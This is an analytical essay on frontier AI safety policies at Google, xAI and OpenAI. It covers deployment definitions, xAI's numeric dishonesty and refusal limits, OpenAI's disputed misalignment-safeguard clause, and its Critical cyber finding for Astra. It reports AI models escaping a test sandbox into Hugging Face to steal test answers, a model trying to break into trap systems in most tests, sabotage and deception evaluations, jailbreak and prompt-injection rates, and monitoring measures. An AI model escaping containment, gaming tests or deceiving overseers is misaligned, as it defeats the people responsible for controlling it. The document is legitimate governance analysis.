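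Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research from Gemini 4 Argon, though the model was taking over some parts of the work while people remained involved. Under Google's definition, a model reaches the critical level for acceleration only once Google or others have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Any advance notice therefore has to come from the alert, because the acceleration has already happened by the time a model reaches the critical level. Anthropic has used an early warning threshold for automated AI research for a similar reason.

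### When a model counts as deployed

All these duties begin with a release, and in 2025 Google and its critics disagreed about what counts as one. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25 without publishing a model card, Google's version of a system card. It called the release "experimental" and told the news site TechCrunch that the card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April.

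By May, Google had changed the label to "preview". The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that Google publishes a detailed technical report once per family of models, and that the next one would come after the 2.5 series was generally available, though the public could already use the model. The labels described how finished Google considered the product, but also determined when outsiders would see the full safety results.

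In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit. The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by the British government's AI Security Institute.

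The critics objected most to Google's delay in informing the public, which its reply did not address. Google could have tested the model thoroughly and still have told the public too late. The critics had the better argument, because the risk from a model depends on who can use it and what it can do, and neither changes when the company removes the word "experimental" from its name.

Google has since clarified part of this. Version 3.1 of the framework requires an assessment before a new frontier model's first "external deployment", which Google DeepMind defines as a release to anyone outside Google. A public preview therefore counts. Small, private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, are exempt if Google's internal reviewers accept the remaining risk.

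The definition establishes when Google must assess a model, but the framework sets no deadline for publishing the assessment, so Google could repeat its 2025 delay without violating its own policy. The framework's section on disclosure mainly concerns telling governments about a model that has reached a critical level and poses a serious risk without adequate safeguards, and even then Google only "aims" to share the information.

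In practice, Google has become faster at publishing safety reports. A reader's review on thezvi, a newsletter about AI, credited it with publishing a model card and safety results together with Gemini 3. Google announced the restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and dated the safety report October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach on October 13. The two-week wait was much shorter than in 2025, and a delay is much less worrying when only a limited group has access to the model than when the general public does.

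### xAI's two numbers

xAI took longer to produce a policy that applied to anything. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft that covered only future models "not currently in development" and promised an updated version within three months. xAI (2025) issued the finished policy six months later, on August 20, along with its first model card, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025).

xAI's policy divides the dangers into malicious use and loss of control, and sets a numerical limit for each. For loss of control, a model must have a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to contradict those beliefs and counts it as dishonest if it does. For malicious use, the model must answer fewer than one in 20 "restricted queries", such as requests for dangerous knowledge about biological and chemical weapons.

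xAI's limits differ from Google's levels in what they measure as well as in precision. Google's levels describe what a model could do without safeguards, while xAI's limits describe how the finished system behaves. A model with expert knowledge of biological weapons would therefore pass xAI's limit as long as it usually refused to share that knowledge. An advantage of this approach is that xAI can require safeguards without first settling whether the model is dangerous, which is difficult. But xAI then has to set the limit so that meeting it shows the safeguards are good enough.

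Within weeks, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that exceeded the policy's limit on dishonesty. According to a critique titled *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI argued that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The policy had no exception for programming models, and one would be odd, since a programming agent works with fewer people watching and has more chances to do damage than a chatbot. xAI also did not say whether it had met its limit on restricted queries, according to the critique.

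xAI replaced the policy on December 31, 2025, with a framework written to comply with California's new law. In it, xAI (2025) sorts the behavior it tests into a model's potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses. xAI again describes its quantitative thresholds as ones that it "may utilize", the same phrase as in August, which is a weak verb for a limit on release. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, and two months later xAI still cited the December framework in the model card for Grok 4.20.

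xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives rates that look excellent for chat. The model violated xAI's refusal policy in about 0% of cases when testers simply asked for harmful things, and in 1% or 2%, depending on the version, when they added a jailbreak. The rates were much worse when the model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. It had a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, and attackers who hid instructions in the material it was reading succeeded 33% of the time.

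Grok 4.20 is well below xAI's limit of one in 20 in chat but six times above it on AgentHarm, where xAI does not apply the limit. The tasks in AgentHarm are generally less catastrophic than help with a biological weapon, so a higher rate may be tolerable there. Still, whether a model meets the limit can depend on which test the company chooses.

### Do numbers solve the problem?

The case of Grok Code Fast 1 is the best argument for numerical limits. A critic could show that xAI had not followed its own rule by comparing one sentence in the policy with one result in the model card. Nobody can check Google's decision on Gemini 3 Pro this way, because "sufficient uplift" allows almost any conclusion that Google's experts find reasonable. A numerical limit also makes it harder for a company to persuade itself, shortly before a launch, that a borderline result is fine.

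Outsiders can run a published benchmark like MASK themselves on models they have access to, but with a company's private collection of restricted questions, they have to trust both the questions and the grading. A numerical limit also means little unless the company fixes the test conditions. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the model refused far more harmful requests when testers included the refusal policy in its instructions. The same model could therefore pass or fail a limit depending on whether the test included that policy.

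A company must also show that its benchmark tracks the danger, and this is the weakest part of xAI's policy. The same critique, republished in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the risk that a model pursues goals of its own with disastrous results. That is slightly overstated, because people oversee AI systems partly by asking them what they have done, and a model that readily lies under pressure is harder to oversee. But nothing suggests that a model becomes dangerous at 50%, or that one at 45% is safe. A capable model with harmful goals might also answer honestly on a benchmark and lie only when lying would advance those goals.

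The limit on restricted queries measures something much closer to the harm, but one in 20 is a loose limit. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent. A company can ban a user who keeps asking, but attackers also learn from refusals and share the tricks that work. An average over a fixed set of questions is a poor measure of what a persistent person can extract, which is why Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks for Opus 4. METR also does not list xAI among the seven companies that committed to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing, so nothing in xAI's policy ensures that the testers try hard.

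Numerical thresholds also become outdated quickly. If Google's policy had set the critical level at nine of the 12 hard challenges solved, Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed it while failing every complete attack. Google would then have had to treat the model as more dangerous than it probably was, or break its own rule, as xAI did. A company can also train its models to score better on a particular benchmark without changing the behavior the benchmark was supposed to measure.

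Google's approach avoids this by leaving the final decision to experts, who can notice that a test has become too easy. The drawback is that every alert so far has led to further analysis and the conclusion that the model is below the level. Those conclusions may all be correct, but they would be more convincing if Google announced, before testing its next model, how many of the 13 complete attacks would put a model at the critical level. Its experts could still overrule the result, but they would have to explain why in public.

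## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed sentence

Critics of Google and xAI objected to how those companies tested their models or when they published the results. OpenAI's critics accepted its determination on GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software on its own, but said OpenAI left out a protection its policy required. OpenAI replied that the policy did not require it, and the dispute is over one line in a table.

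OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The designation was precautionary, like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model was over the threshold, but could not rule it out. Chief executive Sam Altman was less guarded on X, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", Fortune reported.

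### What High means

OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In cybersecurity, that means removing the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale. A model could do this by automating either complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

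OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose one test for each skill. On professional capture-the-flag exercises, GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, up from its predecessor's 87%. The clearest gain was on complete attacks in simulated networks, where it solved 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor solved 8. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

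GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's threshold on all three tests. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. If OpenAI based that judgment on CVE-Bench, which it uses to measure consistency, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 put the two models on opposite sides of the threshold.

OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. Its simulated networks, for example, had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. The security firm Irregular separately tested multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges. The High designation was therefore cautious, and *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised OpenAI for it despite harshly criticizing the release.

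### The disputed line

The framework's main table has a row for each threshold. The row for High in cybersecurity contains, in shortened form:

| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations |
| Associated risk | More attacks of existing kinds. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could get around OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk |
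| Safeguards | Security controls; protection against misuse, for external deployment; protection against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment; contributions to cyberdefense |

OpenAI did have safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and asked frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. Hired testers still found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours of work on one part of the system, and the British government's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI accepted the remaining risk partly because it expected its monitoring to catch people who used jailbreaks.

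The dispute concerns misalignment, the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. A company's staff use its models on sensitive systems, often before release, and a misaligned model with strong hacking skills might escape its sandbox or sabotage research. The table's instruction begins "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", cites an appendix, and applies the requirement to "large-scale internal deployment".

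Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. In a note in the system card, OpenAI had already written that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that High cyber capability alone triggers the requirement. It said it had meant that the safeguards are needed only when this capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

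If the critics' reading is right, OpenAI almost certainly broke its policy. The company had monitored internal use of its models for five months, but its monitors did not stop harmful actions as they happened. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document in which it must show that its protections are sufficient.

### Which reading fits the text?

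OpenAI can cite the middle column of its table, which does contain the words "in conjunction with". The framework requires safeguards that minimize the risk associated with a threshold. If the risk from misalignment arises only when a model has both abilities, it is reasonable to think the safeguards are needed only then.

A second table, on capabilities that OpenAI studies but does not formally track, gives this reading some further support. It lists one potential response to long-range autonomy as requiring a misalignment safeguards report for any model that is High in a tracked category. This requirement would add little for cybersecurity if High capability alone already triggered the safeguards. But it would still add something for biology and AI self-improvement, where the main table does not call for protection against misalignment at the High level, so the second table is compatible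 with both readings.

The critics' reading has more support in the column that lists what OpenAI must do. That column omits the condition about autonomy but includes others, such as "for external deployment", so the drafters evidently could have included the autonomy condition there if they had wanted it to limit the requirement.

The appendix cited in the disputed sentence is stronger evidence. It lists five claims that OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat model describes. If the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could never use this claim. The appendix makes much more sense if High cyber capability triggers the requirement and OpenAI can then meet it by showing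 that the model lacks autonomy.

When it is unclear whether the model can act autonomously over long periods, the critics' reading requires OpenAI to use the safeguards until it shows that the model can't. OpenAI's reading lets it go without them until it has evidence that the model can.

The rule's purpose does not clearly support OpenAI's reading either. Autonomy affects the danger, since a model that loses track of its task after a few minutes is unlikely to run a long covert operation inside a company. But a skilled model might need only a few minutes to disable a monitor. OpenAI's reading also makes the safeguard depend on an ability the company had not promised to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI moved long-range autonomy from its tracked categories, which it tests for every covered deployment, to its research categories, where it promises only to develop better tests and study the threat.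 A model could then become extremely good at hacking without triggering the safeguard, simply because OpenAI had no accepted test for long-range autonomy.

The critics' reading is the better one, but the ambiguity OpenAI claimed is real. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, says that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards, and adds in a footnote that they may apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy. The commentary appeared ten months before anyone had a stake in the answer, and it calls the policy "totally inadequate", so its author had no wish to excuse OpenAI. Mowshowitz and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, however, found the passage unambiguous.

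OpenAI could also argue that the line does not bind it at all. The line appears in a column headed "guidelines", and Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that the policy as a whole guarantees very little. But the line begins with the word "Require", and OpenAI's defense was about what the requirement meant, not whether it was optional.

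### Judging autonomy without a test

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it still had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the model "did not demonstrate" it. OpenAI based this conclusion on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive, or a person he designates, appoints the group's members from among OpenAI's leaders, and the chief executive makes the final decision.

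The system card names one proxy, TerminalBench, which gives a model tasks to carry out through a computer's command line. OpenAI admits that it has no robust tests of long-range autonomy and no thresholds for them. This is a serious gap, because a score can't show that a model is below a threshold that hasn't been set. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on version 2.0 of the benchmark, up from 64% for its predecessor, and that OpenAI promoted the result at launch. OpenAI did not explain why 77.3% was low enough.

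Some of the other evidence supports OpenAI. The model failed Irregular's multi-stage attacks, and it often asked for hints or gave up even though Irregular had told it to continue alone. Other evidence counts against OpenAI. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that the model had improved two games "autonomously over millions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word), with only generic prompts such as "fix the bug". OpenAI also said in the system card itself that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

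OpenAI's definitions make its confidence harder to understand. Its framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out enough steps to realize a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing the model. This is very close to automating a complete attack, one of the two abilities that make a model High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI said it could not rule that ability out. The two differ in that a person might have to choose the target of an automated attack, and long-range autonomy also includes tricking people where the attack requires it. But if OpenAI could not rule out automated attacks, it had little basis for dismissing long-range autonomy.

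The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks of autonomous task completion. The best-known such measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. A model that leads such a benchmark is more autonomous than its rivals, but may still fall short of OpenAI's definition. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from November 2025, METR estimated that another six months of progress on trend would pose little risk in the scenarios it studied. That estimate helps OpenAI's case somewhat, but it also shows that OpenAI could have set a limit in advance on an outside measure instead of asking readers to trust its experts.

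Mowshowitz's best objection is that OpenAI handled the same kind of uncertainty in two ways. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, yet it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy without a test that could rule that out either. Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework has no general rule requiring precaution in such cases, so this was not necessarily a violation. It was still poor reasoning, because wrongly dismissing autonomy could be just as serious as wrongly dismissing cyber capability.

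Apollo Research tested the model for deception and sabotage. It measured low rates of deceptive behavior, but the model scored 0.88 out of 1 on sabotage tasks, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being unable to do harm. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these. However, Apollo's tasks were short and its testers instructed the model to commit the sabotage, so the results do not show that it could do the same undetected in a real company.

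### After the complaint

Since January 2026, California law has required large AI companies to follow their published safety policies, so the allegation was also that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". The state attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but could not comment on any investigation, including whether one existed. No public decision on the complaint appears to have followed.

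OpenAI promised in the system card to clarify its meaning in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. In May it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it named as its official policy under the California law. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. The new document sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers, based on the model's autonomy and ability to deceive, and calls most of this scheme "exploratory". Its section on mitigations promises measures suited to a model's capabilities but omits the older table's list of safeguards for each threshold, and these vaguer promises make it harder to accuse OpenAI of breaking them.

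In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked "where are the safeguards now". The incident shows that the danger described in the table's middle column, a model getting around the sandbox meant to contain it, occurred within five months. It does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February, because the models involved were newer.

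OpenAI then strengthened its internal protections. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it admits that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and internal use of models with tools. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If the alert is of the most serious kind and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI requires it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools, without requiring a separate finding about long-range autonomy. In practice, this rule is closer to the critics' reading than to the one OpenAI defended in February.

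The sentence has apparently not changed. OpenAI wrote in August that it "will evolve" the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 1, still linked to the April 2025 version when it applied the Critical level to a newer model. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that a framework for documenting the safety of training runs was still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists alignment tests and close monitoring among the company's protections for internal deployment, but it describes current practice and does not rewrite the commitment.

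### Who may interpret the promise?

OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence, applied it and then decided what it meant. The framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final word when it is unclear whether the policy covers a model, but has no comparable rule for when the safeguard requirements are unclear. In practice, the company's leadership decides those cases, subject to review by a committee of its board. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release.

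A company has some claim to explain its own words, because drafting mistakes happen and it often knows best what it meant. OpenAI also disclosed the problem itself, when it could have said nothing. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI broke the law, worries that enforcement would punish it for making good commitments and being honest about them. If companies learn that precise promises lead to accusations, they will make fewer of them.

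But the public can rely only on the published text. An explanation that first appears with the release gives nobody time to object, and the company has a strong incentive to choose the meaning that lets it release the model. Courts face a similar problem with contracts, and often read an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it. OpenAI wrote in its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". It could have clarified the sentence then, before it knew which model the rule would affect.

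When a company first publishes an interpretation of its rules alongside a model release, that interpretation should therefore apply only to later models. For the model being released, the company should follow the stricter reasonable reading or openly announce and defend an exception. Anthropic's change to its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 was also suspiciously timed, but Anthropic at least amended the text first, so readers could see that the rule had changed.

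OpenAI may have evidence that would help its case, because its framework commits it to recording the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. A 2025 document showing that the group already understood the safeguards to depend on autonomy would make it much more believable that OpenAI was correcting a drafting error. Such a document would not change what the published sentence required, and outsiders currently have no way to ask for it.

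## OpenAI's Astra and the Critical level for cyberattacks

OpenAI's framework has a second threshold, Critical, which is above High. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It was the first model the company had placed at that level.

OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out the danger, and Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4. With Astra, OpenAI claimed that the model had actually crossed the threshold, which evidence can support or contradict. The claim also triggered a part of the framework that OpenAI had never finished writing.

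### What Critical means

Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. In the first, a model using tools and working "without human intervention" develops functioning zero-day exploits of every severity against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. In the second, the model devises a new kind of attack and carries it out from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a general goal.

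A model at the High level makes existing kinds of attack easier or more frequent, while one at the Critical level creates an unprecedented threat. OpenAI is concerned that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The mention of OpenAI's own infrastructure helps explain why the two levels have different rules. For a High model, OpenAI must have security controls during development, but most other safeguards only have to be ready before release. For a Critical model, it must also reduce the risk sufficiently during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A model that can break into well-defended systems endangers the company training it, and everyone else if somebody steals the weights. The two levels differ less in cybersecurity than in biology, because High already calls for some protection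 against misalignment in large-scale internal use (the requirement at issue with GPT-5.3-Codex), although only Critical clearly covers training.

A rule about development is harder to apply than a rule about release, because testers can only measure how well a model hacks by letting it hack. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models broke into Hugging Face during this kind of test, while running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. By the time a test shows that a model is Critical, the company may already have done something that the Critical safeguards should have contained.

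The framework partly deals with this by calling for extra controls both on models that have reached Critical and on models that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. But the second part depends on good forecasts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

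### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI first concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and it published that finding the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases the conclusion on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. On August 18, in its post on pacing development, OpenAI wrote that it had "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. Two weeks later it dropped the "may", citing additional evidence and evaluations.

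The evidence that OpenAI published on September 1 begins with ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was worried that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On that version, Astra ran code of its own choosing much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, while producing far less text. It also found and used two zero-day flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

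Experts also led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, neither of which OpenAI names. In the browser, Astra combined flaws into an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it chained several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

The perfect ExploitBench score has little bearing on the Critical definition, because the benchmark uses known flaws and the definition concerns unknown ones. The two zero-days and the expert-led tests are much better evidence. They show that Astra could find and exploit new flaws in well-defended software, which is most of what the first route to Critical requires.

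OpenAI's examples are weaker evidence for two words in the definition, "many" and "without". They cover only a browser engine, one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also does not explain how much the experts contributed, which could range from choosing a target to steering the model whenever it got stuck. Its announcement paraphrased the threshold as exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to meet than "without human intervention". A model that needed help with every third step would meet the paraphrase but not the actual threshold. None of the published examples is a complete attack of the kind the second route describes, though a model needs to satisfy only one of the two routes.

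These gaps would matter more if OpenAI had concluded that Astra was below the threshold. If OpenAI is wrong to place Astra at the Critical level, it has protected the model somewhat more heavily than necessary. The company may have gained some publicity from announcing a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, but it delayed a product to do so. The determination is therefore fairly believable, and OpenAI probably has evidence that it did not publish.

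Readers still can't easily tell how OpenAI distinguished "may meet" from "meets". Its framework describes "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance that suggest a model may have reached a level. OpenAI gave none for Astra, so readers don't know which results would have left the model at "may". The distinction was also easy to miss. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) appeared on August 19, when OpenAI had not yet concluded that any model had reached the Critical threshold.

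### Who decided

OpenAI does not name a decision-maker in any of the three posts. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group uses a report on the tests to determine whether the model has crossed the threshold, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on safeguards. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and of the group's recommendation, but the public has no such right.

While OpenAI was assessing Astra, a dispute arose over who was doing the assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, OpenAI divided this work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity.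 The company reportedly called the change streamlining ahead of a planned stock market listing, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The outlet added this response on August 18 and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the claim but relied on others' reporting, so it adds no independent confirmation.

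The two accounts agree that specialists in separate areas lead the work, but differ on whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture, and OpenAI in effect answered that a single manager does. Either arrangement could work. An outsider would need to know how many people do the testing and whether they also answer to managers who want to ship the model, but neither account includes this.

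The reorganization would not have violated the framework, because that assigns the formal duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board. But the group depends on reports that staff prepare, and OpenAI reorganized those staff about a week before its first finding on Astra, if the Financial Times has the date right.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in several steps, not all of them prompted by the Critical threshold. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it first stopped frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In the August post on pacing, OpenAI gave both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing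 down. In September, it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident.

OpenAI tied two narrower steps directly to its August 6 finding. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI then rebuilt the environments in which it trains and tests models. Model-written code must run in stronger isolation, and a single break-in should no longer be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. OpenAI also uses its own models to test these barriers against simulated attacks. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads had not yet moved to the new environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

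OpenAI says its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the "inference compute being monitored", meaning the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the share varies a lot between workloads. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which is an overstatement because the figure excludes all the computing that OpenAI does not monitor. The monitoring still uses a substantial amount of computing power, and a company under pressure from competitors would be tempted to reduce it.

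### The instruction to halt

If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in April 2025 that OpenAI had not yet specified them. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

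Under a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra once it judged the model Critical, and resumed only when the standards existed. Instead, it continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. On August 28 it restarted a large reinforcement learning run it had been holding back, one of several intended for future versions of Astra. Four days later it announced that the current version was Critical.

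OpenAI can defend this in two ways. First, until September 1 it had said only that Astra might be Critical, and the framework doesn't clearly require a halt in that case, though it does call for extra controls. Second, the framework requires OpenAI to specify the standards but not to publish them. OpenAI says it restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and those may be the missing standards.

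The second defense is plausible, but it makes the rule impossible for outsiders to check, since OpenAI could satisfy the rule with a document none of them has seen. In the September announcement's passage on safeguards for critical capabilities, OpenAI writes that it must "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out serious attacks with Astra, and must "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions the model takes on its own. These aims are sensible, but a standard would have to be specific enough for someone to judge whether a given set of safeguards met it. OpenAI should have published such a standard before it restarted the run.

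A month after the restart, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI may well have prepared such documents for the August run, but it published its guidelines for them only after the run.

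### The conditions of release

On September 1, OpenAI also announced that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the framework's test for release. It was still running a new round of attacks on those safeguards, and it left most of the details for the system card it would publish at launch.

In the results OpenAI did publish, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI also relies on separate classifiers and on finding and stopping abusers afterwards. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

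To test whether Astra would misbehave on its own, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and surrounded them with traps, which were security systems that a model could try to break into instead of working on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the failure it knew about, but weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought of yet, especially if the model can recognize a test.

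OpenAI's restriction on access is more reassuring, because it depends less on the model's good behavior. At first, only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access program for defensive security work, would get them next. The published ExploitBench results reflect that level of access, so ordinary users should get a model that is less capable at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to give a specific time frame for general release. The company also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

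Outsiders can check some of these claims much more easily than others:

| OpenAI's claim | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|
| Astra found two zero-days during the V8 test | Partly. The maintainers can confirm the flaws, but not that Astra found them without help |
| It broke a hardened browser and operating system | Not from the announcement, which names neither. The makers could, if OpenAI showed them the attacks |
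| It scored 100% on ExploitBench | Only a tester with Daybreak Blue access or better |
| It refuses 91.5% of attempted tricks | Partly. Users can attack the released model, but need OpenAI's questions to check the figure |
| OpenAI paused training for two weeks and restarted the large run on August 28 | No, without access to internal records |
| Research environments are more secure | No, without an inspection |
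| Monitoring costs about 20% | No. It is OpenAI's own estimate |
| Only selected users get the advanced abilities | Largely, after release, by trying an ordinary account |

Claims about release are mostly easier to check than claims about development, which are the hardest. This is a problem for the Critical level because its purpose is to protect people during development. On August 7, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organizations to test Astra's capabilities. These testers could confirm several of the claims in the table, but the September announcement does not report any of their findings. Even a thorough test of the model would not show whether OpenAI had stopped a training run.

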